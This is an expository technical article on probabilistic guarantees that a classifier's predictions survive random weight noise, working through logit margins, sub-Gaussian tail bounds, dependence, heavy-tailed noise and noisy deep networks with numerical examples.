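# When a classifier's prediction survives random noise in its weights: concentration bounds and logit margins

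## The margin condition and the sub-Gaussian bound

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might identify the animal in a photograph, label an email as spam or not, or predict the next word in a text. Most modern classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and pick the class with the highest one. They compute the logits from the input using numbers called weights, which are set during training and meant to stay fixed afterward.

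The weights a classifier runs with often differ from its original weights. Engineers round weights to save memory, memory cells lose bits, analog chips store values imprecisely, a company retrains a model and gets a near copy, and researchers sometimes add noise on purpose. If W is the original weights and E is a random change, called weight noise, the model that runs uses W + E. The noise changes the logits, and the output deviation is the resulting change in a logit or in the difference between two logits. Prediction agreement means that the models with weights W and W + E choose the same class; otherwise, the prediction has flipped.

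Suppose a classifier with K = 3 classes gives a photograph the logits 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox, so it predicts cat. Cat's pairwise margin is 1.5 over dog and 3.0 over fox, and the smaller of these is the logit margin, m = 1.5. Multiplying every logit by ten would raise the margin to 15 without changing any prediction, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the output deviation caused by the noise.

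### How far the logits can move

If the noise moves every logit by less than m/2, the top class cannot change. Every rival's logit starts at least m below the top logit. The top logit falls by less than m/2 and the rival's rises by less than m/2, so the gap shrinks by less than m and stays positive.

This argument is deterministic and holds whatever causes the logits to move. *ZeroMAG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates add-on weights for brain-signal models, applies it to changed weights, using class probabilities instead of logits. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training method for language and vision-language models, proves it for changed inputs.

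In the example the threshold is 0.75. No larger threshold would work, because if the cat logit falls by 0.75 and the dog logit rises by 0.75, they tie at 3.25.

The condition is safe but can be very wasteful. Suppose the noise adds 5 to every logit. Each has moved far more than 0.75, and cat still leads by 1.5. Only differences between logits matter. So write m_j for the pairwise margin over rival j, and D_j for the change in the top logit minus the logit of j. After the noise the gap is m_j + D_j, and the prediction survives exactly when

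m_j + D_j > 0 for every rival j,

counting a tie as a flip. Dog has to gain 1.5 on cat, fox has to gain 3.0, and anything the three logits do in common drops out. When the scores are linear in the weights, D_j is simply a weighted sum of the noise entries, as *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) writes out.

One way to use these conditions is to find the largest deviation that any allowed disturbance could produce. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026), which compares a classifier with a copy that has rounded weights, defines such a quantity as the largest change in any logit over all inputs in a small ball around the input of interest. If this change is below m/2, the prediction at that input is guaranteed to hold. But a worst-case bound derived only from the size of the weight errors must allow for all of them acting in the same harmful direction, which thousands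 of unrelated errors almost never do.

### Sub-Gaussian tails

To get credit for the cancellation one needs an assumption about chance. The usual one is that the deviation has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Let X be a random quantity and let M(λ) be the mean of exp(λX), its moment generating function. X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy s² if

M(λ) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every real number λ.

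The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a normal variable with mean zero and variance s². The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) use this definition and add the condition that X has mean zero, which the inequality already implies. For small λ, the left side begins with 1 + λ·mean(X), while the right side has no term in λ. Since λ can be positive or negative, the mean must be zero. Comparing the λ² terms then shows that the variance of X is at most the proxy s², and it can be strictly smaller.

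Chernoff's method turns the definition into a tail bound. Fix t > 0 and any λ > 0. Then X ≥ t exactly when exp(λX) ≥ exp(λt). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level, so

P(X ≥ t) ≤ M(λ)·exp(−λt) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2 − λt).

This holds for every positive λ, so choose the best one. The exponent is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at λ = t/s², where it equals −t²/(2s²). Therefore

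P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2s²)),

and the same steps applied to −X bound the other tail. The method carries Herman Chernoff's name because of a 1952 paper, though *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) notes that its roots are older. Some slack comes with it. For a normal variable three standard deviations out, the bound is 0.011 and the true one-sided probability is about 0.0013.

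Hoeffding's lemma gives a value of s² for bounded quantities. If X has mean zero and always lies between a and b, then X is sub-Gaussian with s² = (b − a)²/4. The proof in the lecture notes uses the second derivative of ln M(λ), which is the variance of X under a reweighted version of its distribution. X still lies between a and b after reweighting, so this variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating this bound twice gives the result.

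No smaller constant works for all bounded variables, which is an exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). A variable that equals a or b with equal probability has variance (b − a)²/4, and the proxy can't be smaller than the variance. The lemma can be loose for a particular distribution. For a uniform variable on [−1, 1], the smallest valid proxy is 1/3 but the lemma gives 1, which makes the exponent in the tail bound three times too small.

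Estimating s² from repeated draws of the noise is risky. *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter* (Liu, Xu and Xing, 2026) shows that no estimator converges uniformly over all sub-Gaussian distributions with a given cap on the proxy, because rare events that a sample may never contain can determine the proxy's value. Even for variables on [−1, 1], the worst-case error shrinks only like 1/√(ln n) for n samples, so halving it means raising n to the fourth power. A trustworthy s² generally comes from knowing how the noise arises, as with Hoeffding's lemma, which needs the endpoints of the noise's range but no sample.

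Light tails for each weight error are also not enough, because D_j combines many of these errors and must itself be sub-Gaussian. Proving that from the individual tails normally uses independence. If n errors are independent fair coin flips of ±1, their sum has proxy n, but if they are all the same coin flip, the sum is ±n and the proxy is n². *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) notes more generally that a Hoeffding-type inequality for a weighted sum may fail when its components are arbitrarily dependent.

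### The flip bound

Now suppose that each D_j has mean zero and variance proxy s². Rival j catches up only if D_j falls to −m_j or lower, and the tail bound limits the probability of that to exp(−m_j²/(2s²)). Every m_j is at least m. A flip means that at least one of the K − 1 rivals catches up, and by the union bound the probability of at least one event is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. So

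P(flip) ≤ (K − 1)·exp(−m²/(2s²)).

The union bound does not require the rivals to behave independently, which is fortunate, because every D_j contains the movement of the same top logit. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for m gives the margin that guarantees agreement with probability at least 1 − d:

m ≥ s·√(2 ln((K − 1)/d)).

With s = 0.4, the flip bound for the cat photograph is 0.0018. Keeping the two pairwise margins separate halves this to 0.0009, since the fox logit is so far below the cat logit that its term is negligible. For d = 0.01, the required margin is 1.30, and the photograph's margin is 1.5. The required margin would rise only to 1.92 with 1,000 classes and to 2.27 with 100,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, because the number of classes enters its formula inside a logarithm.

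Here s describes the difference between two logits, and it is easy to use the figure for a single logit by mistake. If each logit has variance proxy r² and the logits move independently, the difference has proxy 2r². In the worst case, where the top logit falls whenever the rival's rises, the proxy is 4r². If they move together, it can be close to zero. Another approach is to require that no single logit move by m/2, which bounds the flip probability by 2K·exp(−m²/(8r²)). The pairwise bound is slightly tighter even in its worst case, and under independence its exponent is twice as large.

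Without the sub-Gaussian assumption, the union bound requires a much larger margin. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* assumes only that the noise entries have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, so it uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a rival catches up by s²/(s² + m²), where s² is now the plain variance. This bound falls polynomially in m. For 1,000 classes and d = 0.01, the union bound then requires a margin of about 316s, compared with 4.8s for sub-Gaussian tails. The paper therefore calls its union bound informative only in extreme cases and mostly works with the average fraction of rivals that stay behind.

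Its experiments suggest that margins correlate with noise tolerance in real models. Across 72 small language models, the ratio of the average pairwise margin to the spread of those margins had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how much Gaussian weight noise a model could tolerate before its loss rose by a set amount. The experiments measured loss rather than changed predictions, but the correlation is in the expected direction.

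The bounds above assume that D_j has mean zero. Noise can also shift a difference in one direction on average, for instance because the network is nonlinear. If it lowers the top class's lead over rival j by b on average, b is subtracted from the margin, and the bound for that rival becomes exp(−(m_j − b)²/(2s²)), valid when m_j is greater than b. In the example, a shift of 0.5 towards dog raises dog's term from 0.0009 to 0.044, about fifty times. The shift is easy to overlook because some texts, including *Mathematics of Data Science*, define sub-Gaussian for X minus its mean. Under that convention, a deviation can be sub-Gaussian with a tiny proxy and still have a mean large enough to change the prediction.

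*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) states a complete theorem of this form, but for noise on the input instead of the weights. The margin must exceed a mean-shift term plus the smaller of two concentration terms, a Hoeffding-type term and a Bernstein-type term that also accounts for the variance. For multiple classes, the theorem adds up the failure probabilities for the rival classes.

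### One input, many inputs, all inputs

"The prediction survives the noise with probability 99%" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in price.

The flip bound above applies to a single input, fixed before the noise E is drawn, so E is the only source of randomness. The required margin is the one already given, with m and s evaluated at that input.

The same argument can cover a finite set of n inputs, with the requirement that a single draw of the noise leave all n predictions unchanged. The union bound then runs over n(K − 1) pairs of an input and a rival, so every input needs a margin of s·√(2 ln(n(K − 1)/d)). For 10,000 photographs in the three-class example, the required margin rises only from 1.30 to 2.15, because n enters through the logarithm. But a set that large will almost certainly include a few photographs with small margins, and a single margin near zero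 invalidates the guarantee for the whole set.

A guarantee for a random input can allow some inputs to have small margins by counting them all as flips. Suppose s = 0.4 everywhere and 3% of inputs have margins below 1.30. The chance of a flip, over the draw of both input and noise, is then at most 3% + 1% = 4%, where the 1% bounds the chance of a flip for inputs with margins of at least 1.30. This bound requires knowing how margins are distributed. If the 3% comes from a sample of 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1.5 percentage points to it at 99% confidence, and the sample has to come from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive. Wang and colleagues warn that a new dataset can shift both the margins and the deviations.

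The 4% is also an average over draws of the noise, and each chip gets only one draw. From the average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most one chip in ten, on average, will disagree with the original model on more than 40% of inputs.

Agreement on all inputs at once is the strongest of the four, and the only one that covers an input somebody chooses after seeing the noise. It usually can't be guaranteed, because inputs near a boundary between two classes have arbitrarily small margins. Theorems instead limit how far the logits move on any input, which gives agreement wherever the margin is more than twice that limit. A union bound over infinitely many inputs is useless, and as *High-Dimensional Statistics* points out, the maximum of infinitely many independent normal variables exceeds any level. A finite limit can still exist because nearby inputs have related deviations,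 but it can be much larger than a typical deviation. In a linear classifier with p input features and independent Gaussian noise, the deviation among inputs of a given length is largest for the one that lines up with the noise, where it is about √p times the typical one.

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses a condition of this type to bound a network's error on new data. The condition is that, with probability at least 1/2, random weight noise changes every logit by less than g/4 on all inputs at once, where g is a chosen margin. Any difference between two logits then changes by less than g/2. To satisfy the condition, the paper assumes that inputs have bounded length. The allowed noise shrinks as the network gets deeper or wider, and as the product of the factors by which its layers can stretch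 a vector grows.

A probability of 1/2 would be a weak guarantee in practice, but it is enough for their proof, which only needs a good share of the noise draws to be harmless. Recent papers still use the condition. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) tightens the limit to g/8 because the inputs move as well, and *A PAC-Bayesian approach to generalization for quantum models* (2026) applies the g/4 version to quantum models. Li and colleagues do not fix the failure probability, and they allow each score to move by half of their chosen margin.

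None of the four implies that the prediction is right. If the photograph shows a dog and the model predicts cat, a large margin makes the mistake more likely to survive the noise. The margin m is measured from the class the undisturbed model chose, so it needs no label. Neyshabur and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead measure the margin from the true class, so theirs is negative whenever the model errs. The two margins are equal when the undisturbed model is correct. Over a population of inputs, noise can raise or lower accuracy by at most the flip rate. For example, if a model is right 92% of the time and noise flips its prediction on at most 4% of inputs, its accuracy under noise is between 88% and 96%.

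## One noisy linear layer, worked in full

The flip bound depends on a variance proxy s² for the change in the difference between two logits. Most neural classifiers end in a linear layer, where s² follows directly from the size of the weight errors. The earlier layers turn the input into a vector h of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W, with one row per class, to give the logits z = Wh. The logit of class k is therefore the sum of W_ki·h_i over all features i.

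Suppose that only W is noisy, h is fixed, and the weight errors E_ki are independent, have mean zero, and are at most e in absolute value. Rounding weights to a grid produces errors of roughly this kind.

### The variance proxy and the required margin

Let c be the top class and j a rival. The noise changes the difference between their logits by

D_j = Σ_i (E_ci − E_ji)·h_i.

With 4,096 features, this is a sum of 8,192 independent terms, half from each row. Each term lies between −e|h_i| and e|h_i|, so Hoeffding's lemma gives it the proxy e²h_i². Because the terms are independent, the moment generating function of their sum is the product of their separate ones. The exponents add, and so do the proxies. Each row contributes e²||h||², where ||h||² is the sum of the squared features, and therefore

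s² = 2e²||h||².

*High-Dimensional Statistics* proves the general rule for weighted sums of independent sub-Gaussian variables. Putting this s² into the flip bound gives

P(flip) ≤ (K − 1)·exp(−m²/(4e²||h||²)),

and solving for the margin gives

m ≥ 2e||h||·√(ln((K − 1)/d)).

With 4,096 features, each +1 or −1, ||h|| is 64, and e = 0.005 gives s = 0.45. For K = 1,000 classes and a failure probability d of one in a million, the logarithm is 20.7 and its square root is 4.55. The required margin is therefore 0.64 × 4.55, or about 2.91.

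The worst-case bound assumes that all 8,192 errors have their maximum size and reduce the gap. Together they would shrink it by 2 × 0.005 × 4,096, or about 41, so a guarantee without probabilistic assumptions requires a margin 14 times as large.

Working with pairs of logits also lowers the required margin. If we instead required that no single logit move by m/2, we would need a margin of 4.19 rather than 2.91. At a margin of 2.91, the single-logit bound only guarantees a flip probability of at most 6%, compared with one in a million for the pairwise bound.

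The difference can be seen in a plot with the fall of the top logit on one axis and the rise of a rival on the other. The prediction can flip only if the two add up to at least m, and the closest such point to the origin is (m/2, m/2), at a distance of m/√2. The rule for single logits also counts (m/2, 0) as a failure, at a distance of m/2. If the noise in the two directions is independent and of equal size, the exponent is proportional to the square of this distance, so it is twice as large for pairs.

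The margin can also be split unevenly, since only one logit has to stay up while 999 have to stay down. The best split allows 1.72 for the top logit's fall and 2.10 for its rivals' rises. The total is 3.82, still well above 2.91. An uneven split can beat the pairwise union bound, because the pairwise bound counts the same fall of the top logit once for every rival, but for d = 0.01 this takes hundreds of billions of classes.

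### Two ways to measure the features

The worst-case margin is 2e||h||_1, where ||h||_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The sub-Gaussian margin uses ||h||, also written ||h||_2, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In this example, ||h||_1 is 4,096 and ||h||_2 is 64, so the first norm is 64 times the second. The sub-Gaussian margin also includes a factor of 4.55 for the number of classes and the failure probability, so the worst-case margin is 64/4.55, or about 14, times as large.

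The advantage grows with the number of features. With 16,384 features of size 1, the sub-Gaussian margin doubles to 5.8 and the worst-case margin quadruples to 164.

The sub-Gaussian bound's advantage disappears when a few features dominate. Suppose h has 16 features of size 16 and the rest are zero. Then ||h||_2 is still 64 and the sub-Gaussian margin is still 2.91, but ||h||_1 is only 256 and the worst-case margin is 2.56. Sixteen errors are too few to rely on cancellation when the allowed failure probability is one in a million. If the nonzero features are equal in size, the two margins are equal at about 21 features, the value of the logarithm in the formula.

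### Errors that are not independent

The proxies added because the noise terms were independent. Li (2024) shows in *A Simple Note on the Basic Properties of Subgaussian Random Variables* that under arbitrary dependence, the scales s add instead of their squares. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the mean of a product even when its factors are dependent. For D_j the scale becomes 2e||h||_1, or about 41 instead of 0.45, and the flip bound would require a margin of 264. The worst-case margin of 41 is much smaller, so a sub-Gaussian bound is of no use here if nothing is known about the dependence.

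A simple example shows that the loss is real. For each logit, one fair coin flip sets the signs of all the errors in its row. On heads, each error is e times the sign of the matching feature, and on tails it is −e times that sign. Each weight error on its own is still +e or −e with equal probability, as it could be under independence. But all the errors in a row push the logit the same way, so it moves by +20.5 or −20.5.

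With two classes, the top logit falls and its rival rises with probability 1/4, which shrinks the gap by 41. The prediction therefore changes with probability 1/4 for any margin below 41. For a margin of 2.91, the bound for independent errors is one in a billion. With 1,000 classes and every rival within 41 of the top logit, the probability is almost 1/2, because some rival is nearly certain to rise whenever the top logit falls.

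If the features are never negative, the errors in a row align with h whenever they all have the same sign. Features are never negative after a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If half of the features are +1 and half are −1, an error shared by all the weights in a row cancels completely. Dependence can even help, because if the two rows have the same errors, both logits change by the same amount and D_j is zero.

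Testing the errors for correlation would detect the shared coin, but the bound can also fail when the errors are uncorrelated. For example, 13 fair coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, can generate the error signs for a row of 4,096 weights. Each sign is the first flip times the product of a different subset of the other twelve. Any two of these signs are independent, but the sum of all 4,096 is +4,096 or −4,096 with probability 1/8,192 each, and zero otherwise.

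If each row gets its own 13 coins and its signs are aligned with h as before, a two-class prediction with margin 2.91 flips in about one of every 4,096 draws. This rate is far below 1/4 but far above one in a billion. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) notes that pairwise independent variables can have a joint distribution with few possible outcomes, and this construction uses that property. The variance of their sum is the same as under full independence, so Chebyshev-type bounds still apply, but Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds do not. In this example, Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the probability of a flip.

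Local dependence weakens the bound less. *Instrumental variables system identification with Lᵖ consistency* (2025) covers sums in which variables at least N positions apart are independent. Its proof splits the variables into N interleaved groups, each containing only independent variables, and then adds the scales of the N groups. The total scale is √N times what full independence would give, up to a constant.

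For example, if each row consists of 64 blocks of 64 weights and each block shares one sign, the required margin rises eightfold to 23. With about 200 weights per block, it reaches 41 and the worst-case bound becomes better. A row then has about 21 independent blocks, the same number at which the crossover occurs for dominant features.

The bound also doesn't need full independence. Suppose the errors arrive one after another, and each has mean zero and size at most e given all the earlier ones. Hoeffding's lemma then applies at every step, the proxies add as before, and the required margin is again 2.91. Such errors are called martingale differences, and Li proves a version of this result for them. An error's size may depend on the earlier errors, as long as its mean given those errors is still zero. Both coin constructions violate this condition, because the later errors are predictable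 after the first few.

The zero-mean assumption matters for a similar reason. If each error has a small bias of 0.0005, a tenth of e, and all the biases reduce the margin, they lower it by an average of 2 × 0.0005 × 4,096 = 4.1, which is more than the original margin of 2.91. The total effect of such biases scales with ||h||_1, but the random part scales with ||h||_2, so in a wide layer even a slight bias can matter more than the noise.

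### Errors without a size limit

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it has no worst-case bound, but the flip bound still applies. If the weight errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.005, D_j is normal with variance 2 × 0.005² × ||h||². The proxy equals this variance, so the required margin is again 2.91.

Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, falling like exp(−t) instead of exp(−t²/2). *High-Dimensional Statistics* uses it as the typical example of noise that is not sub-Gaussian. Its moment generating function is finite only for λ near zero, so no variance proxy works for every λ. But Chernoff's method needs only one good value of λ. In the example layer, the best value is small enough for the moment generating function to be finite, and replacing Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of the same variance raises the required margin by less than 0.01.

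The reason is that D_j combines errors from thousands of features. If the only nonzero feature has size 64, D_j depends on just two Laplace errors. The exact tail probabilities at a margin of 2.91, summed over 999 rivals, are then about 1% instead of less than one in a million.

Chernoff's method fails altogether for still heavier tails. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) points out that a variable with finite variance can have an infinite moment generating function at every λ except zero. The difference of two log-normal variables, which appear in some models of analog memory, behaves this way. Cantelli's inequality still applies because it needs only a finite variance. With 999 rivals and d of one in a million, it requires a margin of about 14,300.

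Independence of the errors does not, in general, guarantee a much better result than that. Suppose each error is +3 or −3 with total probability 2.8 in a million, and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is still 0.005, but a single nonzero error can overturn a margin of 2.91. With two classes, this happens about 1.1% of the time, compared with Cantelli's bound of 2.4%. With 1,000 classes and every rival 2.91 below the top, a flip is almost certain, because there are about 4.1 million weights in which such an error could occur. Hoeffding's lemma applies with e = 3 because the errors are bounded, but the required margin is then about 1,750.

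*Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* describes several ways to estimate a mean from heavy-tailed data, including a 2012 estimator by Olivier Catoni. These estimators require only a finite variance, and they achieve sub-Gaussian accuracy by giving extreme values less influence than a plain average does. A linear layer computes a plain sum, so it doesn't reduce the influence of extreme noise values.

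Another approach is to bound the noise with a cutoff and count the chance of exceeding it toward the allowed failure probability. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* does this for input noise. Its certificate for linear classifiers gives each rival an interval that the noise falls outside with only a small probability, and the failure probability allowed for that rival must exceed this small probability. For weight noise, one can choose a cutoff that all the errors stay within with high probability and use it in place of e. This works well for light tails, but a heavy tail requires a large cutoff and therefore a large margin.

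### When the proxy can equal the variance

Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of an error, so knowing more about its distribution can lower the required margin. The variance proxy can't be smaller than the true variance, and a variable is called strictly sub-Gaussian when its smallest valid proxy equals its variance. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen, 2019) shows that the uniform distribution is strictly sub-Gaussian. For uniform errors between −e and e, the proxy therefore falls from e² to e²/3.

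Their moment test gives a short proof. For a symmetric variable X with mean zero and variance V, it is enough that

mean(X^(2j))/(2j)! ≤ V^j/(2^j·j!) for every j ≥ 2.

The two sides are the coefficients of λ^(2j) in the moment generating functions of X and of a normal variable with the same variance. For the uniform distribution, the mean of X^(2j) is e^(2j)/(2j + 1), so the condition becomes (2j + 1)! ≥ 6^j·j!. The two sides are equal at j = 1. Going from j to j + 1 multiplies the left side by (2j + 3)(2j + 2) and the right side by 6(j + 1), which is smaller, so the inequality holds for every j ≥ 1.

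The required margin shrinks by a factor of √3, from 2.91 to 1.68. If the deviations were exactly normal with the same variance, the margin would be 1.57, so there is little left to gain.

Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025) prove in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* that an error taking equally spaced values with equal probability is also strictly sub-Gaussian. With 16 such values from −e to e, the margin is 1.79. With only two, the errors are random signs of size e, and the margin stays at 2.91.

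Symmetry alone does not make the proxy equal the variance. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a variable that is usually zero and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. If it is nonzero less than a third of the time, its smallest proxy exceeds its variance. If it is nonzero 1% of the time, the proxy is about nine times the variance.

This sparse case also shows that even the smallest proxy can give a larger margin than necessary. Suppose each weight has an error of +e or −e 1% of the time and is otherwise exact. Hoeffding's lemma gives a margin of 2.91, the smallest proxy gives 0.90, and Chernoff's method with the actual moment generating function gives 0.30. A proxy has to bound the moment generating function for every λ, including large values that are irrelevant when thousands of small errors add up. At the λ that matters here, the moment generating function depends almost entirely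 on the variance.

### Noise in a matrix that stores facts

A linear layer can also serve as a linear associative memory, which stores each fact as a key vector u_i paired with a value vector v_i. The key might represent a country and the value its capital. Given the key u_i, the memory scores every stored value v_j by its inner product with Wu_i and retrieves the value with the highest score. Retrieval is therefore classification, with the scores as logits and the facts as classes.

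*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) describes the simplest such memory, which represents each fact as the outer product of its two vectors. Adding up these matrices makes the facts interfere with one another. Retrieving all N facts correctly requires all N(N − 1) pairwise margins to be positive, and the paper's first estimate of capacity uses a union bound over them. The randomness comes from the stored vectors, with no noise added to W.

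*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* adds noise by replacing W with W + σE, where the entries of E are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. For fact i and rival j, D_j has variance σ²||u_i||²·||v_i − v_j||². If the values are perpendicular unit vectors, the last factor is 2, which gives the formula 2e²||h||² with σ in place of e and u_i in place of h. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, the variance is also the variance proxy, so the flip bound applies to each rival, using that rival's margin.

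The paper's theorem covers any such uncorrelated noise, Gaussian or not, and gives a weaker guarantee. Let A be the average of fact i's pairwise margins over all rivals, B their standard deviation, and V the average variance of D_j. The margin-to-spread ratio is A/B. Now draw a rival at random along with the noise. The gap to that rival after the noise has mean A and variance B² + V, so the differences among rivals act like a second source of noise. If A is positive, Cantelli's inequality shows that the average fraction of rivals that stay behind is at least

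A²/(A² + B² + V).

For a guarantee that no rival gets ahead, one multiplies the remaining fraction by the number of rivals, N − 1. The result is below 1 only if

(A/B)² > (N − 2)·(1 + V/B²).

Otherwise the union bound is uninformative. Even with no noise, the squared ratio has to exceed N − 2. The threshold is this high because one close rival among many barely affects an average. Suppose 998 rivals have a margin of 10 and one has a margin of 0.1. The ratio is 32 and its square is 1,018, just above the threshold of 998, yet a deviation of 0.1 is enough to flip the prediction.

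Memories in the paper's theoretical setting fall far short of the threshold. With random Gaussian keys and values, one step of gradient descent from zero gives a squared ratio of about N/g², where g is the number of facts per dimension of the vectors. The union bound is therefore useless whenever g exceeds 1, the case the paper's theory covers. For 8,192 facts in 512 dimensions, the squared ratio is about 32. Even without noise, the bound on the average fraction is then only 97%, so about 250 rivals could still be ahead.

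The ratio may still be useful for ranking models by noise tolerance. The paper reports a correlation of 0.83 across 72 language models, and correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 among models trained with the same optimizer, the procedure that updates weights during training.

The ratio is less reliable for comparing models trained with different optimizers. At small training budgets, it was larger for models trained with Muon than for those trained with AdamW. But the AdamW models tolerated more weight noise in all 36 combinations of model size and training budget, by a median factor of 1.4. Similarly, in simulated memories with 128 dimensions, the ratio was larger for Muon than for gradient descent up to about 4.4 facts per dimension, but measured noise tolerance was higher for gradient descent from about 0.5 facts per dimension onward.

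## Gaussian noise in every layer of a deep network

The bounds for a noisy linear layer assume that the features h are fixed and that the output deviation is a weighted sum of the weight errors. Neither assumption holds if the earlier layers are noisy too. *HiER-BLS* (2026), which describes a shallow classifier with a linear last layer, treats errors in the last layer and errors in the features separately. Gaussian errors in the last layer still give each output a variance of σ²||h||², and a separate bound covers the feature errors. The main difficulty in a deep network is finding that bound.

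In a network with T layers, layer i multiplies its input by a matrix W_i and then applies a ReLU, except that the last layer has no ReLU and outputs the logits. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight replaces W_i with W_i + E_i.

### Products of noise

Two layers without a ReLU compute

(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1)x = W_2W_1x + W_2E_1x + E_2W_1x + E_2E_1x.

The clean output is W_2W_1x. The two terms with a single noise matrix are each normal, so the flip bound could apply to them. But E_2E_1x contains a product of two noise matrices, and it is not sub-Gaussian with any variance proxy.

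The simplest such product is AB, where A and B are independent standard normal variables. For a fixed B, λAB is normal with variance λ²B², so the mean of exp(λAB) is the mean of exp(λ²B²/2). This equals 1/√(1 − λ²) when λ is between −1 and 1 and is infinite otherwise, so AB, like Laplace noise, is not sub-Gaussian. The probability that AB exceeds t falls roughly like exp(−t) for large t. For t = 5 it is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a normal variable with the same mean and variance.

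Most of this effect disappears in wide layers. A hidden layer with 1,000 units adds up 1,000 such products, and the Chernoff bound for their sum at five standard deviations is only 16% larger than the bound for a normal variable.

The tails of a unit's distribution get heavier with depth. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) studies networks in which every weight is Gaussian noise, with no trained part. Units in the first layer are normal, those in the second have tails like exp(−t), and the paper bounds the tails in layer l by exp(−t^(2/l)), up to constants. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates the effect in a simulated ReLU network with 100 layers. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, describe the tails themselves instead of only bounding them, and confirm that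 they get heavier with depth. Bounded activations such as tanh prevent this in the hidden layers, since a bounded unit is always sub-Gaussian.

When the noise in a trained network is small, the product terms are small, because a product of l noise matrices scales as σ^l. These terms matter mainly when the allowed failure probability is tiny or the noise is comparable in size to the weights.

### Shifted averages

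Products of independent noise matrices have mean zero, so in a linear network the average noisy logit equals the clean one. ReLUs break this equality. Suppose noise with standard deviation v is added to a pre-activation (the value that enters a ReLU) of zero. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones, so the unit's average output rises from 0 to 0.40v. The average rise is 0.083v if the clean pre-activation is v above or below zero, and 0.0085v if it is 2v above or below.

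Small rises in many units can add up. Suppose that 1,000 hidden units have pre-activations near zero, that v is 0.01, and that each unit's weight to the rival logit is 0.05 larger than its weight to the top logit. The noise in the first layer then raises the rival logit relative to the top logit by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.009. A margin of 0.1 is about eleven standard deviations and would look safe if the average shift were ignored, but the prediction would flip almost every time. If the weight differences had random signs instead, most of the shift would cancel, leaving a shift of about 0.006.

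This is the mean shift b, which must be subtracted from the margin. A deep network requires two separate bounds, one on how far D_j deviates from its mean and one on how far that mean is from zero.

### Concentration without linearity

For Gaussian noise, the first argument does not require linearity. A function F is L-Lipschitz if |F(u) − F(v)| ≤ L||u − v|| for all u and v, so that it never changes faster than L per unit of distance. If X consists of independent standard normal variables, then

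P(F(X) ≥ mean(F(X)) + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)).

*A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) states the theorem in this form, and *Superconcentration, and randomized Dvoretzky's theorem for spaces with 1-unconditional bases* (2017) credits a version with a worse constant to G. Pisier. The number of variables does not appear in the bound. With noise of standard deviation σ, the deviation from the mean has variance proxy σ²L². For a single noisy layer, D_j has L = √2·||h||, so the variance proxy is 2σ²||h||², as before.

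Rounding errors are bounded rather than Gaussian, and for bounded noise a Lipschitz constant alone does not guarantee Gaussian-like concentration. For example, let F be the Euclidean distance from a sequence of a million fair coin flips, recorded as 0s and 1s, to the nearest sequence with at most 500,000 ones. F is 1-Lipschitz. It equals √k when the flips contain 500,000 + k ones for positive k, and zero otherwise. Since k has a standard deviation of 500, F is zero in about half of the draws and above 22 in about one in six. If a Gaussian-like bound held, F would almost never vary by more than a few units.

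McDiarmid's inequality replaces the Lipschitz condition with a limit for each variable. If changing variable i alone can never move F by more than δ_i, then F minus its mean has variance proxy (δ_1² + δ_2² + …)/4. *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* (2026) derives the tail bound this way. The spin-glass tutorial gives an exponent four times smaller, which would double the required margin. In a linear layer with errors of at most e, δ_i is 2e|h_i| and the proxy is again 2e²||h||². But if F is known only to be L-Lipschitz, each δ_i can be as large as 2eL. With three million weights, the scale s is then about 1,700 times eL.

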